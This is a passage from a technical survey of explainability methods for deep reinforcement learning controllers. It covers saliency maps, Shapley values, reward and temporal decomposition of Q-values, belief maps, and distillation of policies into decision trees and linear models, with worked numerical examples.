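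In the noise test, a random map did better than most of the methods, partly because occlusion and SARFA had made their maps with black patches rather than noise. When Huber and colleagues made SARFA maps with blurring instead, the advantage result for Pac-Man in the noise test rose from −0.74 to 1.12, but SARFA's results in the black test fell to about the level of a random map. A saliency map thus shows how a network responds to one type of damage to the image, and another type can produce a different map.

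Some sensitivities may not appear in any of these maps. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies changes to Atari images that are too subtle for a person to notice but can alter a policy's decisions. Policies trained to be robust were still unstable, but in different directions, which varied much more over time.

Huber and colleagues also ran a randomisation check, which Adebayo and colleagues had proposed for image classifiers. The check replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting with the output layer. If a map reflects what the network learned, it should change a lot. Most methods passed, but randomising the output layer had little effect on maps made with the formula of Greydanus and colleagues.

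The formula itself suggests why. Let h and h′ be the activations of the last hidden layer before and after the blur, and W the weights of the output layer. The saliency is then

½ ‖W(h − h′)‖²

If the output layer's weights W are random and independent, with mean zero and equal variance, this quantity is on average proportional to ‖h − h′‖². The map then shows how far the blur moved the hidden layer, regardless of how the output layer uses it. When Huber and colleagues measured only the chosen action's output, the maps depended far more on the output layer. Using black patches instead of blurring made almost no difference.

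This matters for the actor maps of 2018 because the actor and critic in those networks shared every layer but the last. Adding up the changes in all the logits may therefore partly show what affects the shared layers rather than the actor's choice. The critic's map comes from a single output, so it should have less of this problem. Huber and colleagues tested only deep Q-networks, and the size of the effect in actor-critic networks is unknown.

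### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

Shapley values are a way to divide a result fairly among the players who produced it, and come from the theory of cooperative games. To explain a network, researchers treat the features of a state as the players. They reveal the features one at a time and record how much each one changes the result, averaged over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(C ∪ {i}) − f(C) ]

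The sum runs over every set C of features that leaves out feature i. Here n is the number of features, and f(C) is the result when only the features in C are known.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, point out that f can stand for three different things:

- For behaviour, f is the probability of an action. With some features unknown, it is the average probability over the states the controller visits that match the known features.
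- For outcome, f is the return the controller would really get if it had only the known features in this state and all of them everywhere else.
- For prediction, f is an estimate of the return, such as a critic's output, averaged over matching states.

Their main example is a car that follows road signs showing a direction and a distance. The first sign points right and gives 10 miles, although turning left would be just as short. The second points left and gives 2 miles, and a wrong turn there takes the car off the map. Each move costs 1 and reaching the destination earns 10, so the two junctions are worth 8 and 9. The sign's direction and distance get equal credit:

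| Credit for each feature of the sign | Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First junction | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second junction | +0.25 | +2.5 | +0.25 |

Without either feature, the car's probability of turning right at the first junction is 0.5, the average over the two junctions. Knowing either feature raises this to 1, because 10 miles and a right arrow each occur only at that junction. The feature added first therefore gets a credit of 0.5 and the other gets 0, so each averages 0.25 over the two orders. The outcome credit is 0 because both turns lead to the same return. The prediction credit is negative because knowing the sign lowers the estimated value from the average of 8.5 to 8.

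The difference is greatest in noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent. If the controller also plays perfectly, every game is a draw and every state has a value of 0. In a position where the controller must block a line, the opponent's two marks get the most outcome credit, but every square gets a prediction credit of 0. A perfect critic would output 0 for every position, so explaining its output could not reveal what the actor responds to. Beechey and colleagues point out that several earlier studies applied Shapley values to value functions, and that it is a mistake to read such results as explanations of behaviour.

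The same information can even get both positive and negative credit. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the controller guesses AA and learns that one letter is right. This clue gets positive credit for the next guess and for its outcome, because it narrows down the code. It gets negative credit for the prediction, because it leaves two possible codes, whereas a clue of zero would have left only one.

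A positive credit does not show that the controller uses a feature. The car's distance feature would get 0.25 for behaviour even if the policy used only the arrow, because the two always occur together. Another version of the calculation fills in unknown features with values drawn from other states, and gives unused features no credit. But it may have to run the policy on a sign that never occurs, such as "right, 2 miles". Beechey and colleagues prefer the version that uses only real states, and warn that Shapley values do not show causal mechanisms or a controller's internal reasoning.

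Averaging the credits doesn't summarise the whole policy either. Beechey and colleagues prove that each feature's credits average to exactly zero over the states the controller visits, both for behaviour and for prediction. For example, the prediction credits in the table are −0.25 and +0.25.

Exact calculation also becomes impractical as features are added, because each one doubles the number of feature sets. A 4 by 4 game of Minesweeper has 16 features, and so 65,536 sets, which Beechey and colleagues describe as close to the limit for exact calculation. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) instead train networks to estimate Shapley values. One network learns to predict the policy's action probabilities while some features are hidden. The most accurate prediction possible is the average over states that match the visible features,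 which is the quantity f(C) for behaviour. Another network learns to output the Shapley values for any state. Beechey and Şimşek prove that both networks would be exact if they were flexible enough and perfectly trained. In practice, errors in both networks affect the explanation.

### Most claims from saliency maps had not been tested

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers for claims that researchers had based on saliency maps of reinforcement learning controllers. They found 46 such claims in 11 of the papers. Forty proposed an explanation of the controller's behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence, and for one of them this was more saliency maps from additional runs.

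Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses of this kind on actor-critic controllers. They used versions of Atari games that let them change the game's state, such as the position of a wall, so the altered images still followed the game's rules. They made saliency maps by blurring patches, hiding whole objects and computing gradients.

One hypothesis was that a Breakout controller had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, a tunnel should be salient wherever it appears. When Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks to the left, the tunnel became less salient, and when they moved them to the right, it became more salient, so the original pattern depended on the tunnel's location. This counts against the controller having learned a general rule about tunnels, but the test measured only the saliency maps, not where the controller sent the ball.

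In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the controller's own character, which suggested that the controller used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues froze the displayed score, reset it, randomised it or made it count down. The controller earned less reward, by amounts that depended on the change, but the salience of the score varied over time in nearly the same way as before. The maps correctly indicated that the score affected the controller's play, but not how it did so or which changes would do the most harm.

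The third hypothesis was that enemies became more salient as they came closer, as the maps seemed to show. In 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and salience ranged from −0.30 to +0.12 across the five enemies. When Atrey and colleagues changed the enemies' positions, the correlation was between −0.06 and +0.04 for all five, so there was no sign that distance affected salience.

They concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring a controller's behaviour but not for explaining it. A map can still suggest a hypothesis, which they recommend stating in a testable form: certain objects are salient, so the controller has learned a certain representation, which leads to a certain behaviour. Greydanus and colleagues had already used maps in this way for Ms. Pac-Man. Their controller played badly, and the maps did not highlight the ghosts it should have avoided, so they checked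 the rewards and found no penalty for getting caught by a ghost. Their account of the Pong controller can also be tested, because a memorised series of moves should fail if the opponent starts to move differently.

### Following saliency through training

Beylier and colleagues designed their attention trajectories partly to answer this criticism. They use a method that starts from the network's output and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn, keeping the total constant, until every pixel has a share, called its relevance. They then add up the relevance of all the pixels that belong to an object:

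h(o) = average over frames of Σₖ Rₖ × Rₖ(o)

Rₖ is the relevance of unit k in the last hidden layer to the output, and Rₖ(o) is the relevance of object o to that unit. Every checkpoint uses the same labelled frames, so any change in an object's share must come from the network's weights. A bright or sharp-edged object may still get too large a share, but that bias alone would not make the share change during training.

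Beylier and colleagues trained ten Breakout controllers with each of four algorithms. In all of them, relevance moved from the bricks and the score to the ball and paddle early in training, before their play had noticeably improved. Later, the bricks' share of relevance rose to about 60% in deep Q-networks and a close variant, while it was about 20% in PPO and A2C, a relative of A3C.

Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks to check whether this difference affected behaviour. The Q-networks lost most of their score, sometimes nearly all of it, while the PPO and A2C controllers played about as well as before. Changing the score display and the colour of the wall above it had no measurable effect on any of the controllers. Three other saliency methods also showed that the Q-networks relied heavily on bricks.

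Beylier and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the replay memory that Q-networks learn from. Q-networks also have to estimate values, and the remaining bricks determine how much reward is still to come. But this does not clearly explain the difference, because PPO and A2C also train a critic, which in these networks shared the layer they examined. The study compared algorithms, not the actor with the critic, so the trajectories do not show which of the two uses the ball or the bricks.

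In another experiment, they added to Pong a second ball that earned no reward. The controllers' maps still gave it some relevance. In trials where a controller could reach only one of the two balls, it sometimes went for the unrewarded one, which confirmed the unintended habit the maps had suggested. Swapping the colours of the balls did not change the controllers' preferences.

In a third case, a controller trained with PPO had to press one of four buttons with a simulated human arm. The network received camera images and readings of the arm's joints and muscles. The arm readings received most of the relevance, perhaps because the buttons never moved and the controller could memorise their positions. When Beylier and colleagues trained new controllers with buttons that shifted by up to 10 centimetres, the buttons in the image became significantly more relevant. These controllers also performed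 far worse, averaging −4.5 compared with 76.4, so the two groups differed in skill as well as in what they relied on. Moving the buttons for a controller trained with fixed ones would test more directly whether it had memorised their positions.

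## Splitting a Q-value into its sources

Researchers apply saliency maps to a network after training it. They can also design the critic from the start to output several numbers with known meanings that add up to the Q-value. They have split Q-values by the type of reward, by when rewards arrive and by the states that the controller will visit.

### One value for each type of reward

Many reward functions are sums. A delivery robot might earn points for parcels and lose points for draining its battery, but ordinary training adds these together before the critic learns from them. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, kept them separate. Their controller learns one Q-function for each type of reward c and picks the action with the highest total:

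Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a)

Suppose the robot is at the junction and has learned these values:

| | Right | Left | Right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 12 | 4 | +8 |
| Battery | −3 | +1 | −4 |
| Total | 9 | 5 | +4 |

An ordinary deep Q-network would output only the totals, 9 and 5. The last column, which Juozapaitis and colleagues call a reward difference explanation, shows that going right is 8 better for deliveries and 4 worse for the battery.

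### Every part must follow the same policy

The total is exact because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. But this works only if every component predicts its type of reward under the same policy. An earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), breaks this condition by training each component as if the controller would follow the best policy for that reward alone.

Suppose that after turning right the robot can either deliver a parcel worth 10 or visit a charger worth 4, but not both. With a discount factor of 0.9, the right turn has a Q-value of 9 in HRA's delivery component and 3.6 in its battery component. These add up to 12.6, but the robot can earn at most 9 by turning right. If turning left were worth 10, the robot would wrongly turn right.

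Juozapaitis and colleagues used a method called decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ), which first finds the next action with the highest total and then uses that action in every component's target:

a⁺ = the action a′ with the highest Σ Q_c(s′,a′)

target for component c = r_c + γQ_c(s′,a⁺)

In the example, a⁺ is the action of delivering the parcel, so the battery component for the right turn falls to 0 and the total is 9. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that the components converge to their correct values under the best policy if the program stores them in a table and keeps trying every action in every state. The proof does not cover neural networks, so they tested a deep version in a grid world small enough to calculate the true components. The deep version's errors fell almost to zero, while HRA's remained large.

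The components also showed why HRA failed. In a cell directly below some treasure, the HRA controller kept moving right into a wall until the episode ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode immediately. The gold component gave every other action extra value because a policy that pursued only gold could still collect some afterward. The treasure component gave those actions about as much value as taking the treasure, because a policy that pursued only treasure could still come back for it.

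A third method, drSARSA, updates every component using the next action the training policy takes, even when that action is random exploration. The components are consistent with each other, but they describe the exploring policy rather than the finished controller, which no longer acts at random.

### The few reasons that settle a choice

A list of differences becomes hard to read when there are many types of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which has two parts. The positive part is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. The negative part is the smallest set of disadvantages that shows why every advantage in the positive part is needed.

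At the junction, going right has an advantage of 8 for delivery and a disadvantage of 4 for the battery. The 8 outweighs the 4, so the positive part is "delivery". To find the negative part, the program removes the smallest advantage from the positive part and adds up the rest. Delivery is the only advantage there, so the total is 0. The battery's 4 exceeds that, so the negative part is "battery". With only two types of reward, the explanation is no shorter than the full list.

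Now suppose that going right has advantages of 6 for delivery and 5 for speed, and disadvantages of 6.5 for the battery and 0.5 for comfort. The overall preference is still 4. Delivery alone does not outweigh the disadvantages, which total 7, so the positive part is "delivery and speed". Without speed, the advantage would be only 6, less than the battery's disadvantage of 6.5. The negative part is therefore "battery", and the explanation leaves out comfort.

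Juozapaitis and colleagues applied this to Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a controller fires a spacecraft's engines to land it. The reward included shaping terms, which guide learning by encouraging things like low speed and closeness to the landing pad. Near the pad, where they expected the crash penalty to matter most, the shaping terms for speed and distance accounted for the controller's choice. They found much the same at other decision points.

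That is useful to a developer who wants safe landing to influence the controller's choices, but it does not show that the controller ignores crashes. Each Q-value estimates the future reward if the controller takes a given action and then follows its usual policy. If that policy can correct one badly timed engine burn, the predicted crash penalty will be nearly the same for both actions and will mostly cancel out when one Q-value is subtracted from the other.

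### A flight controller

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Flight Control through Reward Decomposition*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Lemos (2022) used the deep version of drQ to control a simulated Cessna Citation 500, a small business jet. The controller had to follow a target pitch angle, keep the load on passengers between 0.7 and 1.3 g, and stay above 1,900 metres. Each of these aims had its own reward and its own Q-network. Twenty times a second, the controller chose whether to move the elevator (the tail surface that tilts the nose up or down) by 0.1 degrees in either direction or leave it still.

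In one test, 2.5 seconds into the flight, the nose was moving down towards its target and the load had reached the lower limit of 0.7 g. The controller kept the elevator where it was. The Q-values for each reward type did little to explain this choice, because they looked almost the same for all three actions. The differences between those values showed more clearly that lowering the nose faster would have improved tracking but reduced comfort by more, while lowering it more slowly would have improved comfort but worsened tracking by more.

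Other charts were harder to interpret. At 4.2 seconds, the altitude component slightly favoured lowering the nose further, towards the altitude limit. Lemos often found such values when the aircraft was far above the limit. He suggests that the controller had learned to avoid descending only when it was close to the limit. The chart alone cannot show whether the value was right for that policy or an error in the network.

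A difference chart covers only one moment. To summarise a longer stretch of flight, Lemos counted how often each type of reward appeared in the positive part of the minimal explanations.

In a small comparison, the split controller performed about as well as an ordinary deep Q-network but took considerably longer to train. It also had to choose from a short list of actions, whereas a real elevator moves continuously. Lemos did not test the explanations on pilots and relied on an earlier study of a strategy game for evidence that such explanations help people.

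### What people learned from reward bars

For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) recruited 124 people who were not computer science majors and had never taken an AI course. They watched a controller play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of the objects on a map divided into quarters. The controller had six Q-functions for rewards such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones.

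At each of 14 decision points, participants predicted which object the controller would attack and then saw what it did. One group saw no explanation, a second saw saliency maps, a third saw bars showing each type of reward for every action, and a fourth saw both the maps and the bars. At the end, participants described how the controller made its decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

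People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Neither kind of explanation alone produced a significant improvement over no explanation. When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, the two that saw reward bars did better than the two that did not (p = 0.012). The evidence for an equivalent effect of saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

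The explanations did not reliably help people predict the controller's moves, and no group's predictions improved over the session. At three decision points, people with both explanations predicted worst and people with no explanations predicted best. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Reward bars seem to have helped people understand the controller's general goals more than they helped people predict its next move.

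The reward bars also helped some people notice a flaw. The components for damage to friendly units were often very negative even when the controller was considering an attack on an enemy, yet the finished controller never seemed to attack a friendly unit if it had another option. Only eight participants pointed this out, and all had seen reward bars. Anderson and colleagues traced the problem to drSARSA, which had included the random attacks on friendly units that the controller made while exploring. The bars may therefore have been accurate for the exploring policy but misleading about the finished controller.

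Later researchers have often combined reward decomposition with other explanations, and Saulières lists six works that do so. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) describes one such method, which draws the Q-values for each subtask as heat maps, and notes that the heat maps are hard to interpret and have not been evaluated with users.

### When the rewards arrive

Knowing the type of reward does not reveal when it will arrive. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. Their critic instead outputs the discounted reward it predicts for each step:

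| | Now | 1 step later | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both routes earn 4 points before discounting, so the drone prefers the coins only because they arrive sooner.

For each action, the network outputs a list containing the expected reward at each of the next N steps and one number for all later rewards combined. In training, the target for the first position is the reward just received. The target for each later position except the last is the discounted prediction one position earlier in the next state's list, and the target for the last is the discounted sum of that list's final two numbers. Many different lists have the same sum, so the network did not learn the correct list when Towers and colleagues trained only their sum, the Q-value. For a network that is already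 trained, nobody can work out the list from the Q-value alone.

Towers and colleagues therefore retrained existing deep Q-networks for three Atari games. The new networks scored about as well as the originals, for example 399 compared with 387 in Breakout, and training ran about 10% slower. The lists explain the retrained networks rather than the originals, though their Q-values were close.

In one Space Invaders scene, the predicted rewards peaked clearly 6 and 15 steps ahead, while predictions for later rewards were spread over several steps. The program capped each reward at 1 and these games give no negative rewards, so each undiscounted prediction is also the probability of earning a reward at that step.

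The lists can also make saliency maps more specific. In a Breakout scene, the map for the next step's reward highlighted the ball, while the map for the reward 40 steps ahead gave more weight to the bricks. A map of the whole Q-value would mix the two, which may help explain why Beylier and colleagues found that deep Q-networks relied so heavily on bricks.

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, produce a similar forecast without retraining the controller. They train separate estimators to predict what will happen at each future step if a given policy stays in control. The estimators can predict events as well as rewards and split the rewards by type and time at once.

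A forecast like this has to stop somewhere. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, the part of the Q-value beyond a horizon of H steps can be as large as

γᴴ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, the largest possible Q-value is 100, and rewards after the first 40 steps can contribute up to about 67 of that. A 40-step forecast can therefore leave out most of the reasons for an action if the important rewards come late.

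### Which states lie ahead

Even a complete list of future rewards does not show where the controller will go to get them. *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, by Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), addresses this with a belief map, H(s,a). The map records how often the controller is expected to visit each state and take each action there, with later visits discounted. Every time the program updates a Q-value, it also moves the map towards

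1(s,a) + γH(s′,a⁺)

where 1(s,a) counts the present visit and a⁺ is the next action with the highest Q-value. Multiplying each expected visit by the reward for it, and adding up the results, gives the Q-value:

Q(s,a) = Σ H(s,a)[x,u] × R(x,u)

The sum runs over every state x and action u.

Suppose turning right at the junction leads to a fork where both exits give a reward of 10. The Q-value of turning right is 0.9 × 10 = 9 whichever exit the robot would take. If it would take the upper exit, the belief map contains 0.9 expected visits to that exit and none to the lower one. Yau and colleagues use a similar example to prove that if several policies are equally good, nobody can reliably recover the expected future from Q-values alone. They conclude that a controller has to learn this information alongside its Q-values.

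The proof does not rule out other ways of explaining a finished controller. An experimenter could run the robot and see which exit it takes, and the estimators of Ruggeri and colleagues learn from this kind of experience. But observing the controller does not reveal which futures shaped its Q-values during training, and those can differ from what happens when the finished controller runs.

In a blackjack example from Yau and colleagues, a controller trained on a small, fixed set of experiences stopped taking cards too early. Its belief map gave more weight to going bust than a well-trained controller's map did, which explains its caution. Playing out more hands would show the true risk of going bust, but not the exaggerated risk the controller had learned.

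The belief map is guaranteed to match the Q-values only when both are tables that start at zero. Neural networks start with random weights, so they lack this guarantee, although Yau and colleagues still got informative maps from deep Q-networks. The size of the map is a bigger obstacle. For the task of balancing a pole on a cart, they divided the possible states into just 162 cells, and the network that produced the map still needed 648 outputs. Mapping every possible Atari screen would be impossible. Yau and colleagues suggest mapping a small set of named concepts instead, such as a pinned piece in chess.

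### Splitting the critic of an actor-critic

The components of a Q-value directly explain a deep Q-network's choice of action, but in an actor-critic method they explain only the critic. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) studied the actor-critic case with SAC-D, a version of SAC whose critics output one value for each type of reward and another for the entropy bonus.

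SAC uses the lower of two critics' estimates. When the estimates have several parts, applying this rule to each part can give a total lower than either critic's. Suppose one critic predicts 12 for delivery and −5 for the battery, a total of 7, and the other predicts 10 and −2, a total of 8. Taking the lower value for each part gives 10 and −5, a total of 5. SAC-D avoids this by taking every part from the critic with the lower total. With a further change to balance conflicting updates, SAC-D did slightly better than SAC on average across eight simulated tasks.

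MacGlashan and colleagues also measured how much each type of reward influences the actor's training. They compared the slope of the full Q-value with its slope when they left out one component:

influence of c = λ‖∇ₐQ(s,a) − ∇ₐQ_without c(s,a)‖

Here λ is a step size. Since the components add up, the difference between the two slopes is the slope of component c. A component worth 100 at every steering angle would have the longest bar in a chart but no influence on the actor's steering, because its slope is zero.

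They used this measure to find out why a two-legged robot often stood still early in training on an obstacle course. The penalty for falling had far more influence at that stage than the reward for moving forward. When they started with a very small penalty and gradually raised it to its normal size, the robot moved forward more and learned faster. The diagnosis led to a change that had the predicted effect, which is better evidence than a plausible chart.

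Still, influence describes how the critic affects the actor during training, not how the trained actor computes its actions. As MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge, the critic and actor are more closely linked in SAC and DDPG than in methods that train the actor on the returns it actually receives. PPO relies partly on such returns, and its critic usually estimates only V(s), so splitting that estimate would not compare the available actions.

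In *Unified Policy Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation* (2026), the actor and both critics share one set of coefficients, which weight the learned parts of the policy and of the value function. This makes it easier to match a part of the critic with a part of the actor, but it does not give the coefficients readable meanings like "delivery" or "battery".

### Errors in the parts

A split critic can still be inaccurate, and its parts can be wrong even when their total is correct. If the delivery value at the junction were 3 too low and the battery value 3 too high, the robot would make the same choice, but the reasons for it would look different.

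Some parts of a Q-value are easier to check than the total. The crash reward in Lunar Lander is never positive, so a positive prediction for it must be wrong. MacGlashan and colleagues found such predictions in SAC-D. Forcing these predictions to stay negative made the values easier to interpret but did not change how well the controller learned. Juozapaitis and colleagues found much larger errors of this kind in HRA, where the optimiser had produced small positive values early in training and later updates had amplified them.

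Comparing each component with the rewards that followed can reveal other faults. In Lunar Lander, the predicted landing reward stayed flat after touchdown, although the true value kept rising as the reward came closer. MacGlashan and colleagues found that the simulator gave the reward only after many steps, during which the controller's observations did not change. When they added how long the spacecraft had been still to the observations, the predictions improved markedly.

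### Rewards that do not split

Reward decomposition needs a reward that is a sum of meaningful parts. CoinRun gives a reward only for reaching the coin, so its critic would have a single component, and decomposition would not show that the critic's values peaked at the wall. Splitting the Q-value by time could show when the critic predicted a reward, and a belief map could show where, but neither would show whether the actor was heading there.

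Developers also have to choose the parts and name them. *TalkToAgent* (2025) gives this job to a language model, which reads the code of a reward function and rewrites it as a list of named components. A program can check that the components add up to the original reward, but the same total can be divided in many ways, so someone still has to judge whether the names are accurate and the split is useful.

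When the only reward comes at the end of a long task, it may have to be split by subtask. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo and Sinha, 2026) does this for language models that act as agents. It divides the reward for a whole attempt among a fixed list of subtasks and computes a separate advantage for each by comparing a group of attempts. It then gives most of the credit to the text around the step where each subtask affected the outcome. The method has no critic to explain, and the parts show how training assigned credit for past attempts, not what will follow from the model's next action.

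## Copying the controller into a simpler model

Training a surrogate policy to make the same choices as an actor is a more direct way to explain the actor than splitting its critic's Q-values. The surrogate can be a decision tree, a list of rules or a few linear formulas. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) lists three uses for it: as the controller itself, as a safety monitor or as an explanation. Performing well is enough for a surrogate that replaces the network, but not for one that explains it, which has to match the network's choices.

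### Why plain imitation fails

The simplest method, behaviour cloning, records each state the original controller visits and the action it chooses there, then trains a simpler model to predict the action from the state. But once the copy is running, its own actions determine which states come next. One mistake can lead to a state the original never visited, where the copy has no training examples and is likely to make another mistake.

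Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain how quickly these errors can add up in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. A copy that errs with probability ε in the states the original visits can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps, instead of the Tε it would make if its error rate stayed at ε. Suppose a copy errs 1% of the time in familiar states and gets every step wrong after its first error. In 100 steps it would make about 37 mistakes on average, instead of 1.

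Their solution is a loop called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Run the original controller and record the states and actions.
2. Train a copy on everything recorded so far.
3. Run the copy, and for each state it reaches, record the action the original would have chosen there.
4. Add these records to the dataset and go back to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the program keeps the copy that does best in validation. The dataset now includes what the original would do after the copy's mistakes. Ross and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, the copy's extra cost is at most about

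u × T × ε

where ε is now the error rate in states that the copies themselves reach, and u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the original takes over straight afterwards. If the original can recover within a few steps, u is small. If one wrong action lets a balanced pole fall, u can be as large as all the remaining reward, and the limit is no better than for behaviour cloning.

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods by making about 40,000 copies of trained controllers. DAgger made better copies than behaviour cloning for both simple control tasks and simulated robots. The copies almost always matched the originals on the simple tasks, but on average they did worse than the originals on the robots and on Atari games. No type of copy was best on every task. Small neural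 networks tended to do best on the simple tasks, and trees on Atari.

### VIPER uses the critic to decide what to copy

DAgger gives every state the same importance. A small decision tree cannot reproduce every choice, so it should get the important ones right. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore weight each state by the most that a wrong action could cost there:

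w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s,a)

Here V and Q are the values under the original policy. If that policy always goes right at the junction, V is 9 and the lowest Q-value is 5, so the weight is 4. At another junction where the two actions are worth 9 and 8.9, the weight is only 0.1.

Their method, VIPER, adds this weight to the DAgger loop. In each round, the program runs the latest tree (or the original network in the first round) and adds every state reached to the dataset, along with the original network's action in that state. It then draws a training set from the dataset, choosing each record with probability proportional to its weight, and fits a decision tree to it. Each node of the tree is either a test, such as "is the ball's height below 12?", or a leaf that gives an action. After the last round, the program returns the tree that did best in validation.

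If both junctions are equally common in the dataset, the first appears in the training set 40 times as often as the second. A tree too small to get both right will therefore tend to get the first one right.

Bastani and colleagues justify the weight with an exact result. The return a copy loses compared with the original is the sum of V(s) − Q(s,a) over the states the copy visits, where a is the copy's action. VIPER uses the worst action instead of the copy's, so its weight is an upper limit on the loss in each state. The weight can be far higher than the actual loss. With three exits worth 9, 8.9 and 0, the weight is 9, although confusing the best two would lower the return by only 0.1.

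The tree learns to copy the original policy's actions, but the critic's values determine which actions are most important to copy correctly. The critic's errors therefore affect the tree, unless they are the same for every action and cancel out of the weight. Suppose the critic wrongly values going left at the first junction at 8.9 instead of 5. The weight falls from 4 to 0.1, and a small tree might go left there, even though the original policy always goes right and the critic's error doesn't affect its choice.

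PPO's critic estimates only V, not the Q-values needed to compute the weight. Bastani and colleagues instead use the logarithm of each action's probability in place of its Q-value. If V is also replaced by the log probability of the most likely action, the junction's weight is about 1.4 when the actor goes right 80% of the time and 2.9 when it goes right 95% of the time. The actions are worth 9 and 5 in both cases, so this weight measures how strongly the actor prefers an action, not how much reward depends on the choice.

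The trees matched or nearly matched the original networks:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three scores are the highest possible. In Atari Pong, DAgger without the weights needed a tree of 7,967 nodes for a perfect score. For a score of 20, it needed 3,459 nodes, while VIPER needed 127. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

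### Proofs about the tree

Bastani and colleagues wanted decision trees mainly because a program can prove facts about how they behave. A tree divides the possible states into regions and assigns one action to each, so a solver can check every case. In Atari Pong, they calculated how far a state could change before the tree's action might change. This took less than three seconds per state. For a neural network playing the same game, a verification tool took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four states and did not finish within an hour on the fifth.

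In a simplified Pong where a wall replaces the opponent, Bastani and colleagues used a solver to check whether the tree copied from the network could ever lose. The tree had a perfect score in testing, but the solver found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. They added one test at the top of the tree to correct this, then proved in under five seconds that the new tree never loses. The original network did not fail in that case, so copying had introduced the flaw. The proof does not apply to the network, however, and they could not tell whether it failed in other cases.

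The same limit applies to more recent work on drones. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) copied the policies of five to seven simulated drones that send each other messages into decision trees. The trees had about 1,800 tests each and chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of cases. A model built from the trees gave a collision probability of 0.3%, below the threshold of 1%. When they ran the original networks in simulation, the results differed from those for the trees by less than 0.6 percentage points.

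The simulations are good statistical evidence about the networks, but they do not prove the networks safe. At a disagreement rate of 2.1%, a tree and its network would differ about four times per drone in an episode of 200 steps. Collisions are much rarer than these disagreements, so high average agreement alone could not rule out that the networks cause collisions in the situations where the trees act differently.

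### Linear formulas

DAgger and VIPER need access to the original controller throughout training. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, instead train a linear policy on a fixed set of recorded episodes. Each update moves the copy's weights in the direction

∇J − η∇L

where J is the average advantage, under the original policy, of the copy's actions, and L is the squared difference between the two policies' action probabilities. The setting η controls how much the copy should imitate the original and how much it should favour actions with high advantages.

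They tested this on a pendulum task with 100 possible actions, many of which had the same effect. Compared with imitation alone, adding the advantage term raised the average score and made results more consistent. The term wasn't needed in Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley.

In a third test, the original was a trading program that estimated Q-values with boosted decision trees instead of a neural network. The linear copy's rule was essentially to buy when buyers at the best price want more units than sellers are offering, and to sell when they want fewer. The rule was profitable in a simulation without transaction costs. But the original's importance scores were high for most of its inputs, so the rule may be a better description of what made money than of how the original decided.

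### Dividing the states into regions

A single linear formula is often too simple to control a robot. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) divides the states into regions and uses a different linear policy in each. Every region has a centre, and each state belongs to the region with the nearest centre. This arrangement is called a Voronoi diagram.

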